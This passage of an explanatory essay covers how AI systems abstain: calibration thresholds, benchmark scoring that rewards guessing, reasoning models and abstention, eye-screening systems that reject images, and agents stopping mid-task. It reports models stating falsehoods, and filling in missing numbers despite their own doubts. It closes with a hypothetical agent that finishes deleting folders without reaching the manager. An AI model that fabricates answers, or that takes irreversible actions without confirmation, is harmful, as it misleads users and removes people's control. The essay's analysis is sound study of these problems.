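All these guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration set. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of those and questions from other sources, such as news articles and trivia. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on the Wikipedia questions and 45% on the others. Using one threshold for both therefore released too many answers to the unfamiliar questions.

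To keep accuracy at 80%, the system could answer 48% of the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate program to predict the model's errors, using familiar questions and some unfamiliar ones from a different source than the test questions. This raised coverage to 56%, against an ideal of 75%, so training the program on questions that don't fully match the test can still help.

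The problem persists with newer models. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets in 16 tests where the models' overall error rate was above the target. The risk exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't prevent this, though it helped when the data changed gradually. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), two standard calibration methods exceeded a 20% target in all ten runs when medical exam questions changed from easy to hard.

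A threshold set on one task can work on a similar one. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one test of factual accuracy in long texts and used them on another. The risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, although the trade-off between risk and coverage got worse.

### Thresholds after a clarifying turn

A stop-loss rule releases confident answers on the first turn, so the questions that reach a clarifying turn are harder. In the test of BAG, for example, Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers were right for only 13.2% of the questions it asked the user about. If the replies hadn't helped at all, then by Kotte's formula the system would have had to withhold at least 86% of those answers to reach a 5% risk.

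Replies help with some questions, but not all. Suppose a threshold releases 1,000 answers on the first turn, 900 to easy questions and 100 to hard ones. If 2% of the answers to easy questions and 15% of the answers to hard ones are wrong, there are 33 errors. The upper bound on the error rate is 4.4%, so the threshold meets a 5% target.

After a clarifying turn, the same threshold releases another 200 answers, half to easy questions and half to hard ones. If the error rates for easy and hard questions stay the same, 17 of these answers are wrong, or 8.5%. Across all 1,200 answers, 50 are wrong, or 4.2%, so a check on the overall error rate would miss the higher rate after clarification.

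In a closely parallel case, Salem and colleagues' system first applies the threshold for the most specific group, then passes any unanswered question to a more general group. The leftover questions are harder on average, so Salem and colleagues calibrate each later threshold only on the questions that reach it. Their tests used multiple-choice questions without clarification, and the size of the effect after a user's reply remains unmeasured.

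For a stop-loss rule, the developer would run calibration questions through the whole loop and set a second threshold using only the conversations that reach a clarifying turn. If a δ of 0.05 is split equally between the two thresholds, the second needs at least 72 released answers with no errors to meet a 5% error target. If one question in five gets a clarifying turn and the system then answers half of those, this takes about 720 calibration questions, and more if any answer is wrong. The strict guarantee also requires separate questions for each threshold, because the first threshold determines which questions reach the second.

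The replies have to be realistic too, because a threshold calibrated with a simulated user as unhelpful as BAG's may not suit real conversations. Rewording the clarifying questions could also make the threshold unsuitable.

The second threshold may be no stricter than the first. *SHIFT-JEV* recommends calibrating separately on ordinary and shifted data and using the stricter result, but in its experiments the shifted data rarely produced a stricter threshold. Clarification could also make some systems' scores more reliable, since a clear question removes one source of error. A developer can find out only by grading answers given after clarification.

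## How test scoring affects whether chatbots abstain

Whoever deploys a model can set a threshold for its answers, but how readily the model guesses depends partly on how its developers measured progress. Most public tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is one reason chatbots keep stating falsehoods instead of admitting they don't know.

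Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that guesses gains about 20 points and loses no points for its 80 or so wrong answers. This is the L = 0 case of the threshold formula, where any confidence above zero justifies an answer. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one with the same knowledge that sometimes abstains.

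Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. These include MMLU-Pro, which uses multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model writes software patches that must pass checks. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. A request for clarification usually earns nothing either, so a chatbot with a stop-loss rule would lose points both when it asks and when it withholds an answer.

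Gaps in a model's knowledge come from its training text, not from how it is scored. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to withhold those answers, but developers who judge that training by accuracy have little reason to teach it this.

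### Announcing the penalty

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and tell the model the penalty. The test sets a confidence target t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error. This reverses the threshold formula, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1 point for t = 0.5 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 points for t = 0.9. The table shows the average score for answering. Abstaining scores 0 in every column.

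| Confidence | No penalty | t = 0.5, error costs 1 | t = 0.9, error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −7 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. The less familiar part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question, and to do so in tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single level of caution will score best on every test. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every penalty level by answering more often when the penalty is low and abstaining more often when it is high.

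Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call this an open rubric and offer a version that is easier to explain. A right answer scores 1, an error scores 0, and abstaining scores t. If t is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1 for a right answer, −3 for an error and 0 for abstaining, which are the scores in the penalty version for t = 0.75.

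### Two models with nearly equal accuracy

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions published by OpenAI. The company used it in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) to compare two of its smaller models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Neither gpt-5-thinking-mini nor o4-mini could search the web, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. o4-mini's accuracy was two percentage points higher, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, with 20.7 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's 20.25. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini should have abstained more at that penalty, because 54% of the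 answers it gave were wrong.

The example supports OpenAI's case well, but it isn't typical of the GPT-5 family. The larger gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong in Wizwand's list, so it abstained on only about 5% of the questions. The comparison also can't show that accuracy scoring made o4-mini guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its lower accuracy, so the pressure to score well on accuracy evidently has limits.

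Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested how a simple method for reducing errors fares under accuracy scoring. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then gives its first answer if it judges the two consistent and abstains otherwise. The method reduced both errors and accuracy in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some loss of accuracy was almost certain, because a method that only withholds answers cannot add correct ones. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject any such method, however well it chose which answers to withhold.

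### Would models act on a stated penalty?

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt helps only if the model can use that information. Two of the small models that Terven and colleagues trained hardly responded when the prompt required more confidence. GPT-5-mini gave a more encouraging result, becoming more accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA once the questions stated how they would be scored. It must have abstained on some questions that it could answer correctly and was willing to answer when guessing was clearly allowed.

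The penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to choose. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, and test designers can't know which kind of question a model will face in use. Kalai and colleagues accept that the targets will be somewhat arbitrary. They argue that a model that adapts to any stated target would also suit applications where mistakes are more or less harmful than the test designers anticipated, though that depends on the deployer telling the model how harmful mistakes are.

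Web search reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but test scoring still rewards guessing on the rest. When the search finds nothing useful, a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues define an error by the question and the response alone, so their definition doesn't cover misunderstandings that clarification could resolve. In their example, a user who asks about phones and means landlines gets an answer about mobile phones, which doesn't count as an error. A fair test of a stop-loss rule would have to specify what the user meant, answer the system's clarifying questions, and score the final response.

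### Questions that have no good answer

A scoring rule also can't help a model that doesn't notice anything wrong. *AbstentionBench*, which researchers at Meta released in June 2025, tests this with more than 35,000 questions. The researchers reviewed 82 existing datasets and ended up with a collection of 20, including three that they adapted themselves. They grouped the reasons for abstaining into six kinds:

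- **Unknown answer:** nobody has established the answer, and more detail wouldn't help.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective question:** the answer depends on a personal view.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary fact is missing, as when an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight.
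- **Underspecified intent:** the wording leaves it unclear what the user wants to know.

For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers took a solvable problem and deleted everything before its final question. This produced pairs in which a chatbot should answer the original version and abstain on the shortened one.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to judge whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample, so small differences between models' scores mean little. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. A model that declined every question would have perfect recall, but the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it was generally high.

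The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, all of which newer models have since replaced. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference, and Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. This suggests that abstention does not automatically improve with general ability.

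### What reasoning training does

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check. *AbstentionBench* compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% worse on average after the reasoning training. It was worse even in maths and science, where the training had improved accuracy on answerable questions.

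When the researchers raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed level or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer. Sometimes they made up the missing number and calculated with it. The earlier test of ambiguous questions from AmbigQA showed the same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it.

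The researchers suspect that the training reward is responsible. They tested Tülu 3, a family of models, using the copies its developers published after each stage of training. The first two stages, which use example responses and people's preferences, mostly improved abstention. Abstention got worse after the third, which rewards verifiably correct results. If the practice problems all have answers, abstaining is never rewarded, so training would encourage guessing just as testing does. The experiment didn't isolate that cause, though.

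A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models do so, with no significant loss of precision. The models therefore keep some of their ability to abstain after the training.

However, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the first SimpleQA tests, which were run without web browsing. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise that it doesn't know. SimpleQA's questions are complete and have answers, whereas many in *AbstentionBench* lack information or contain a false assumption. Reasoning could help a model recognise when it doesn't know an answer, but also lead it to fill in information missing from a question. This explanation is only a guess, because the two tests used mostly different models.

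### Rewarding a model for stopping early

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026) found the same weakness in newer models and tested training meant to correct it. The study compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six models on 500 questions from *AbstentionBench* and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school maths problems with one quantity removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the reasoning versions.

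The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their chain of thought, but still wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. People spent about the same time on both kinds. In an online experiment with 83 participants after exclusions, people were better at identifying unanswerable questions than any of the reasoning models. But their task was easier, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

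The researchers' method, SURE, rewards a model for being right and deducts points for reasoning that continues after it has noticed the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, n is the number of sentences in the chain of thought, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. On an unanswerable question, abstaining is correct. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences in total. Its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12, it gets 0.917, and if it writes all 40 and then guesses, it gets 0.125. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing information later, but the trained models mostly shortened their reasoning instead.

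The paper reports on four trained models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Its results section gives an average gain in abstention recall of 0.175, while its abstract gives 14.7%. Chains of thought became 44% shorter overall, and on unanswerable questions they fell from 1,261 tokens to 591. Accuracy on answerable questions dropped by 0.03.

Efficiency may not explain most of the improvement in abstention. A simpler reward, given only for correct responses, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 0.02. Both rewards gave full marks for abstaining when a question had no answer, and about 60% of the training questions had none. This fits the scoring argument fairly well, since the models abstained more once they could earn points for it. SURE's clearer benefit is saving computation without the 0.09 loss of accuracy that came with a plain length penalty.

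The models had not seen the test questions during this training, but the questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions. It's uncertain whether the training would have the same effect on larger models or with other kinds of missing information.

### A public ranking that deducts points

Two months after Kalai and colleagues published their argument, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test that penalises errors. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search or other tools. The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

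100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

Partly right answers and abstentions score 0. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, so a model should answer when its confidence is above 0.5. The prompt doesn't state that threshold. It only tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, so the test is less explicit about its scoring than the 2025 proposal recommends.

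A request for more context counts as an abstention, and a hedged answer can too. In one grading example, a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have. The response counts as not attempted, even though one of the names is correct.

The published accuracy and error figures from the launch are enough to calculate how other penalties would have changed the ranking. The scores below are approximate.

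| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Error costs 0.5 | Error costs 1 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 39 | 14 | −10 | −410 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 39 | 19 | 0 | −310 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 36 | 20 | 5 | −240 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 16 | 5 | −6 | −180 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 ties for first place when errors carry no penalty and comes last when the penalty is 1 or more. Claude 4.5 Haiku answers far fewer questions correctly than the other three models, but it outscores them when the penalty is 9. The calculation rescores answers that the models gave under one set of instructions. If the prompt had stated the penalty, they might have answered fewer questions.

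A model that always abstained would have ranked fourth of the 36 models in the paper. Jackson and colleagues consider this a limitation and suggest lowering the penalty to 0.5, which would also lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third. But if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model with a negative score is worse than one that never answers. The test's designers selected questions that current models found hard, so a negative score doesn't mean that a model does more harm than good on everyday questions.

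*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis later added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score, and dropped MMLU-Pro. This is part of the remedy, because a penalty for errors now affects the index's rankings. SWE-bench and the other established tests would still need new scoring rules.

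### Frontier models in 2026

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. After the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. On accuracy alone, GPT-5.5 came first with 57%. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes it as knowing more than its peers but admitting ignorance less often.

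The order at the top depended on the scoring rule again after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Artificial Analysis then listed GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind with 43, while Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67%. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of questions a model got wrong:

| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Index |
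|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

The improvement has come mostly from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.1's share of correct answers was 31 points higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's, but its share of wrong answers was only 7 points lower, and it abstained on at most 9% of the questions. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test to version 1.1, so small differences between dates may not mean much, but these differences are large.

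About a quarter of Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, which is acceptable when the penalty for an error is 1 point. With a penalty of 4 points, it would score 67 − 4 × 24 = −29, and anyone using it on questions like these would do better with no answers, unless a filter withheld many of the wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. OpenAI uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so o4-mini's 75% on SimpleQA would be 99% by Artificial Analysis's definition. By that definition, Fable 5.1's rate works out at roughly 73%, compared with 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but that doesn't prove Fable's judgement is worse. A model that is 75% confident on every question, and right 75% of the time, should answer them all if a wrong answer loses one point.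 It would score 50 on the index, and its hallucination rate would be 100% because it never abstains.

The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's autumn 2026 ranking is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Small models may be able to detect their limits more easily. In OpenAI's example, a model with no ability in Māori can simply abstain from a question in that language, while a model with a little has to estimate whether it is enough to answer.

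## Eye-screening systems that decline to grade an image

A test can score an abstention as zero, but in a clinic somebody has to deal with it. Automated screening for diabetic retinopathy is one example. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. A screening system looks for signs such as leaking vessels in photographs that a nurse or assistant takes during a check-up.

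Before it looks for disease, the system checks whether the photographs are good enough to grade. If they aren't, it asks for new ones, and if those aren't good enough either, it gives no result. A retake therefore works like a clarifying turn, except that the operator supplies new photographs instead of a reply.

### Six attempts at a photograph

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested one such system, IDx-DR, at ten primary-care sites in the United States. They enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no history of retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the results until the trial ended.

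The protocol worked like this:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye.
2. The system checks the focus, colour balance, exposure and area of retina shown. If it rejects the photographs, it indicates whether the fault lies in the field of view or the image quality.
3. The operator has three attempts. If they all fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eyedrops, which can take 30 minutes, and has three more.
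4. If the photographs pass, the system reports whether it has detected more than mild disease. If all six attempts fail, it reports "insufficient image quality".

Abràmoff and colleagues give the share of patients who needed each number of retries. Those shares seem to leave out the 33 patients who never got a result. Assuming that all 33 used six attempts, each attempt went roughly as follows:

| Attempt | Patients | Got a result | Success rate |
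|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 852 | 530 | 62% |
| 2 | 322 | 70 | 22% |
| 3 | 252 | 26 | 10% |
| 4, after eyedrops | 226 | 161 | 71% |
| 5 | 65 | 28 | 43% |
| 6 | 37 | 4 | 11% |

Repeating the same step soon stopped helping, but the eyedrops made a big difference. Similarly, trying another approach with RoomLine's callers worked better than asking them to rephrase.

The third attempt is a borderline case. Skipping it would have avoided 252 attempts but meant eyedrops for 26 more patients. At 30 minutes per patient, the eyedrops would take 780 minutes, so third attempts save time only if each takes less than about three minutes.

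### The patients without a result

To check IDx-DR's results, certified photographers photographed a wider area of the same patients' retinas, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the images. Of the 852 patients with a completed expert grading, IDx-DR gave a result for 819, or 96.1%. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flagged, was 87.2%, above the trial's target of 85%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it cleared, was 90.7% after a correction for the trial's deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients, above the target of 82.5%. The US Food and Drug Administration then authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the image.

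Sensitivity and specificity cover only the patients who got a result. Of the 33 who didn't, ten had the disease. In the trial, the system sent their "insufficient image quality" output to the research organisation managing the study, and the paper doesn't describe what care followed.

The service's performance depends partly on what the clinic does with patients whose images the system declines to grade. If the clinic sends them home, the service finds 173 of 208 patients with the disease, or 83%, which is below the trial's target. If the clinic refers them all to a specialist, the service finds 183, or 88%, but 23 people without the disease are also referred unnecessarily, and the uncorrected specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3%.

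The rule also protects only against errors caused by poor images. A sharp photograph always gets a definite result, however faint the signs of disease, because the system has no output for an uncertain diagnosis. All 25 cases that IDx-DR missed had passed the quality check.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how a similar system from Google fitted into the work of 11 clinics in Thailand. Over eight months, they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients.

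Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues report that nurses typically emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, and results came back one to two weeks later. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message, and the answer usually took days. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

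In practice, it rejected more than a fifth of the images. (This figure isn't directly comparable with IDx-DR's 4%, which counts patients after up to six attempts.) Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Poor internet connections slowed the work further, because the system analysed images online. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

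Patients without a result had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some had no car, and the trip could mean missing a day's work, whereas a chatbot's handoff may take only a few minutes of a customer's time. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed that a rejected image showed no disease. Some spent time retaking or editing images, hoping the system would accept them.

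Google had good reasons for a strict limit. It had trained the system on high-quality scans, and Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that a blur or dark area can hide a part of the eye that the system needs to see for a definite result. A photograph may therefore show no damage even when the eye is damaged. Telling that patient there is no disease would give false reassurance, and the next check might be a year away.

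However, clinicians with different experience and equipment disagree about which photographs are readable. The researchers therefore changed the protocol during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and referred the patient only if necessary. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The team later held workshops in which nurses and specialists at future sites designed their own procedures.

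### Why an accurate system caused unnecessary journeys

Under the original protocol, patients without a result had to travel to a specialist, as did patients with a positive one. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and the system gives no result for 200 of them. If 10% of both the graded and ungraded patients have the disease, and the system clears 90% of the healthy patients it grades, it wrongly refers 72 people. Automatically referring the ungraded patients sends another 180 healthy people to a specialist, but the system's accuracy figures leave them out.

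This doesn't mean that automatic referral is wrong. The payoffs used earlier for chatbots' answers can help here, but screening needs a separate penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose a missed disease costs 19 and a needless referral costs 1:

| Decision | Patient has the disease | Patient doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 1 | −1 |
| Send home | −19 | 1 |

For the 33 patients without a result in the IDx-DR trial, referral scores 10 − 23 = −13, and sending them home scores 23 − 190 = −167. With these penalties, referral is better whenever more than one patient in 11 has the disease. The trial deliberately recruited high-risk patients, so the rate in ordinary clinics may be closer to one in 11. Missed cases also vary in seriousness. IDx-DR caught 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight, so most of its misses were less urgent.

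The value of a repeat visit depends on the patient. A visit that leads to the right diagnosis is worth 1 minus the burden of making it. If time and travel amount to a burden of 0.5, the visit is worth 0.5. For somebody who loses a day's pay, the burden might be 1.5, which makes the value −0.5. By the earlier formula, the system should tell the first patient there is no disease only if it is more than 97.5% sure, but 92.5% is enough for the second. An image-quality limit that suits a city hospital can therefore be too strict for a rural clinic. To use these thresholds, developers would have to measure how often the system is right at each level of image quality.

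The calculation also assumes that the patient comes back. A patient who doesn't is in the same position as one the clinic sent home, and that outcome scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1 on average if 10% have the disease. If enough patients drop out, a rule that withholds doubtful results can do more harm than one that releases them.

Review by a remote specialist avoids most of these drawbacks, because the patient travels only if the specialist can't read the photograph either or sees signs of disease. But it takes up specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

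### Ungradable rates in later studies

Google's model had screened more than 600,000 patients worldwide by February 2025, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening*. A Thai study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The study's reported referral rate of 31.5% combines patients referred for ungradable images, disease and poor eyesight. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* (2025), the system's immediate feedback reduced the number of ungradable images, as did a policy of dilating pupils in a hospital study.

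Rejection rates still vary widely. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of systems in clinical use, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable in several studies. In another study, the AI system rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%. If the system rejected every image the ophthalmologist did, the ophthalmologist could have graded 20 of every 36 images it rejected. This supports the change Google's team made in Thailand, although one study can't show how often specialists elsewhere could grade rejected images.

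Some abstentions happen because images are missing, not because they are blurred. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) reports that IDx-DR couldn't analyse 7.8% of patients because of missing images, compared with 5.7% for its rival RetCAD. IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. RetCAD accepts between one and eight images and can analyse a single eye.

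A low ungradable rate can mean that a system is grading images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that an AI system at a public health centre in India accepted 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 ungradable, so the system gave results for at least 46 eyes that people couldn't assess. It also found only 11 cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, where the graders found 34. Few patients had to come back because of a poor photograph, but some were probably falsely reassured.

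Studies also define ungradable images differently. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) counts an image as ungradable if either of two human graders rejects it. Requiring both to reject it would give a lower rate for the same photographs. Many studies leave ungradable images out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies did so. The accuracy figures in those studies apply only to patients whose images could be graded.

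### Who goes without a result

Eye-screening systems are more likely to decline to grade images from patients with cataracts, because a clouded lens makes the retina harder to photograph. In the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues couldn't fully analyse the data for 29% of the participants who had a clouded lens or one that graders couldn't assess, compared with 5% of the others. These figures include 40 people who lacked an expert grading, so they overstate how often the system itself gave no result. Some patients with cataracts would benefit from seeing an eye specialist anyway, so referring them when the system gives no result is less wasteful.

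The trial also couldn't fully analyse the data for 13% of Black participants, compared with 6% of white participants. The paper reports no significant difference by race, though a standard test on just these two groups would show one. The cause is unclear because the numbers are small and include cases where the expert grading was missing.

Abstention can also have unequal effects on the people who do get a result. Suppose a system grades 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B, then withholds its least confident results:

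| Group | Right at first | Withheld | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 140 right, 60 wrong | 670 of 700 (96%) |
| B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 18 right, 22 wrong | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Both | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 158 right, 82 wrong | 692 of 760 (91%) |

Average accuracy rises by six points, but group B's falls by three. Withholding results raises a group's accuracy only if the withheld results are wrong more often than the group's results overall. In group B, 60% of all results were wrong but only 55% of the withheld ones, because the system assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes. The system also withholds 40% of group B's results, compared with 22% of group A's.

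In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They tested models on five datasets, each containing a clue that usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. One model identified people's hair colour from photographs, with gender as the clue. In the group where it did worst, fewer than half of its answers were right, and its accuracy there fell further as it abstained more.

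Elsewhere, accuracy improved for every group, but the gap between groups widened. One model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it withheld half of its answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The worst group's error rate therefore rose from one and a half times the other group's to five times.

In chest X-rays, a model can learn to recognise fluid around the lung by the tube that doctors use to drain it. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated. Abstaining more often didn't reliably improve accuracy for these patients.

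Jones and colleagues also prove a general result about confidence scores, which they count as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. If these scores form a symmetric distribution that meets a condition on its shape, as bell curves do, a stricter threshold raises accuracy in a group that starts at 50% or more and lowers it in a group that starts below 50%.

The remedy they tested is to make the model's accuracy more equal across groups before it abstains. A training method called group DRO minimises the error of the group with the highest error, instead of the average error. Models trained this way had similar accuracy across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy in the worst group at a rate close to what equal treatment would give. Small gaps remained in two of the five datasets, including the chest X-rays.

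Group DRO requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to. Salem and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group, which requires similar information when the system is in use and reduces coverage. Jones and colleagues leave to future research the drawbacks of abstaining and whether it is fair to abstain more often in some groups than in others. In eye screening, a system could be equally accurate for patients with and without cataracts and still make far more of those with cataracts travel to a second appointment.

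## Agents that must stop in the middle of a task

An eye-screening system that declines to grade a photograph leaves the patient's eye unchanged. But an agent, a language model that can take actions such as moving files or running commands, may have already made many changes by the time it becomes unsure. Stopping then can leave things worse than finishing the task or never starting it.

### Half of a file migration

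Suppose an office manager tells an agent to "move the current projects to the new drive and delete the rest". The agent moves or deletes the 40 project folders one at a time. The manager has gone home by the time it reaches the 26th, which is labelled "finished" but contains a drawing that somebody edited yesterday.

The drawing will be lost if the agent deletes the folder and there is no backup, but stopping now would leave the staff with projects split between two drives in the morning. The recent edit also suggests that the same label may have been wrong for folders the agent has already deleted.

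The earlier threshold formula shows how a half-finished task changes the decision. Suppose finishing correctly is worth 1 and a wrong deletion is worth −19. Before the agent starts, stopping is worth 0, so it needs a confidence of 0.95. Halfway through, if leaving the drives split is worth −4, the threshold falls to (19 − 4)/20, or 0.75. An agent that is 85% sure what the manager meant shouldn't start without asking, but if it has already started and can't reach anybody, it should finish. This result is uncomfortable because a wrong deletion is just as harmful as before, and it is a good reason to look for doubts early.

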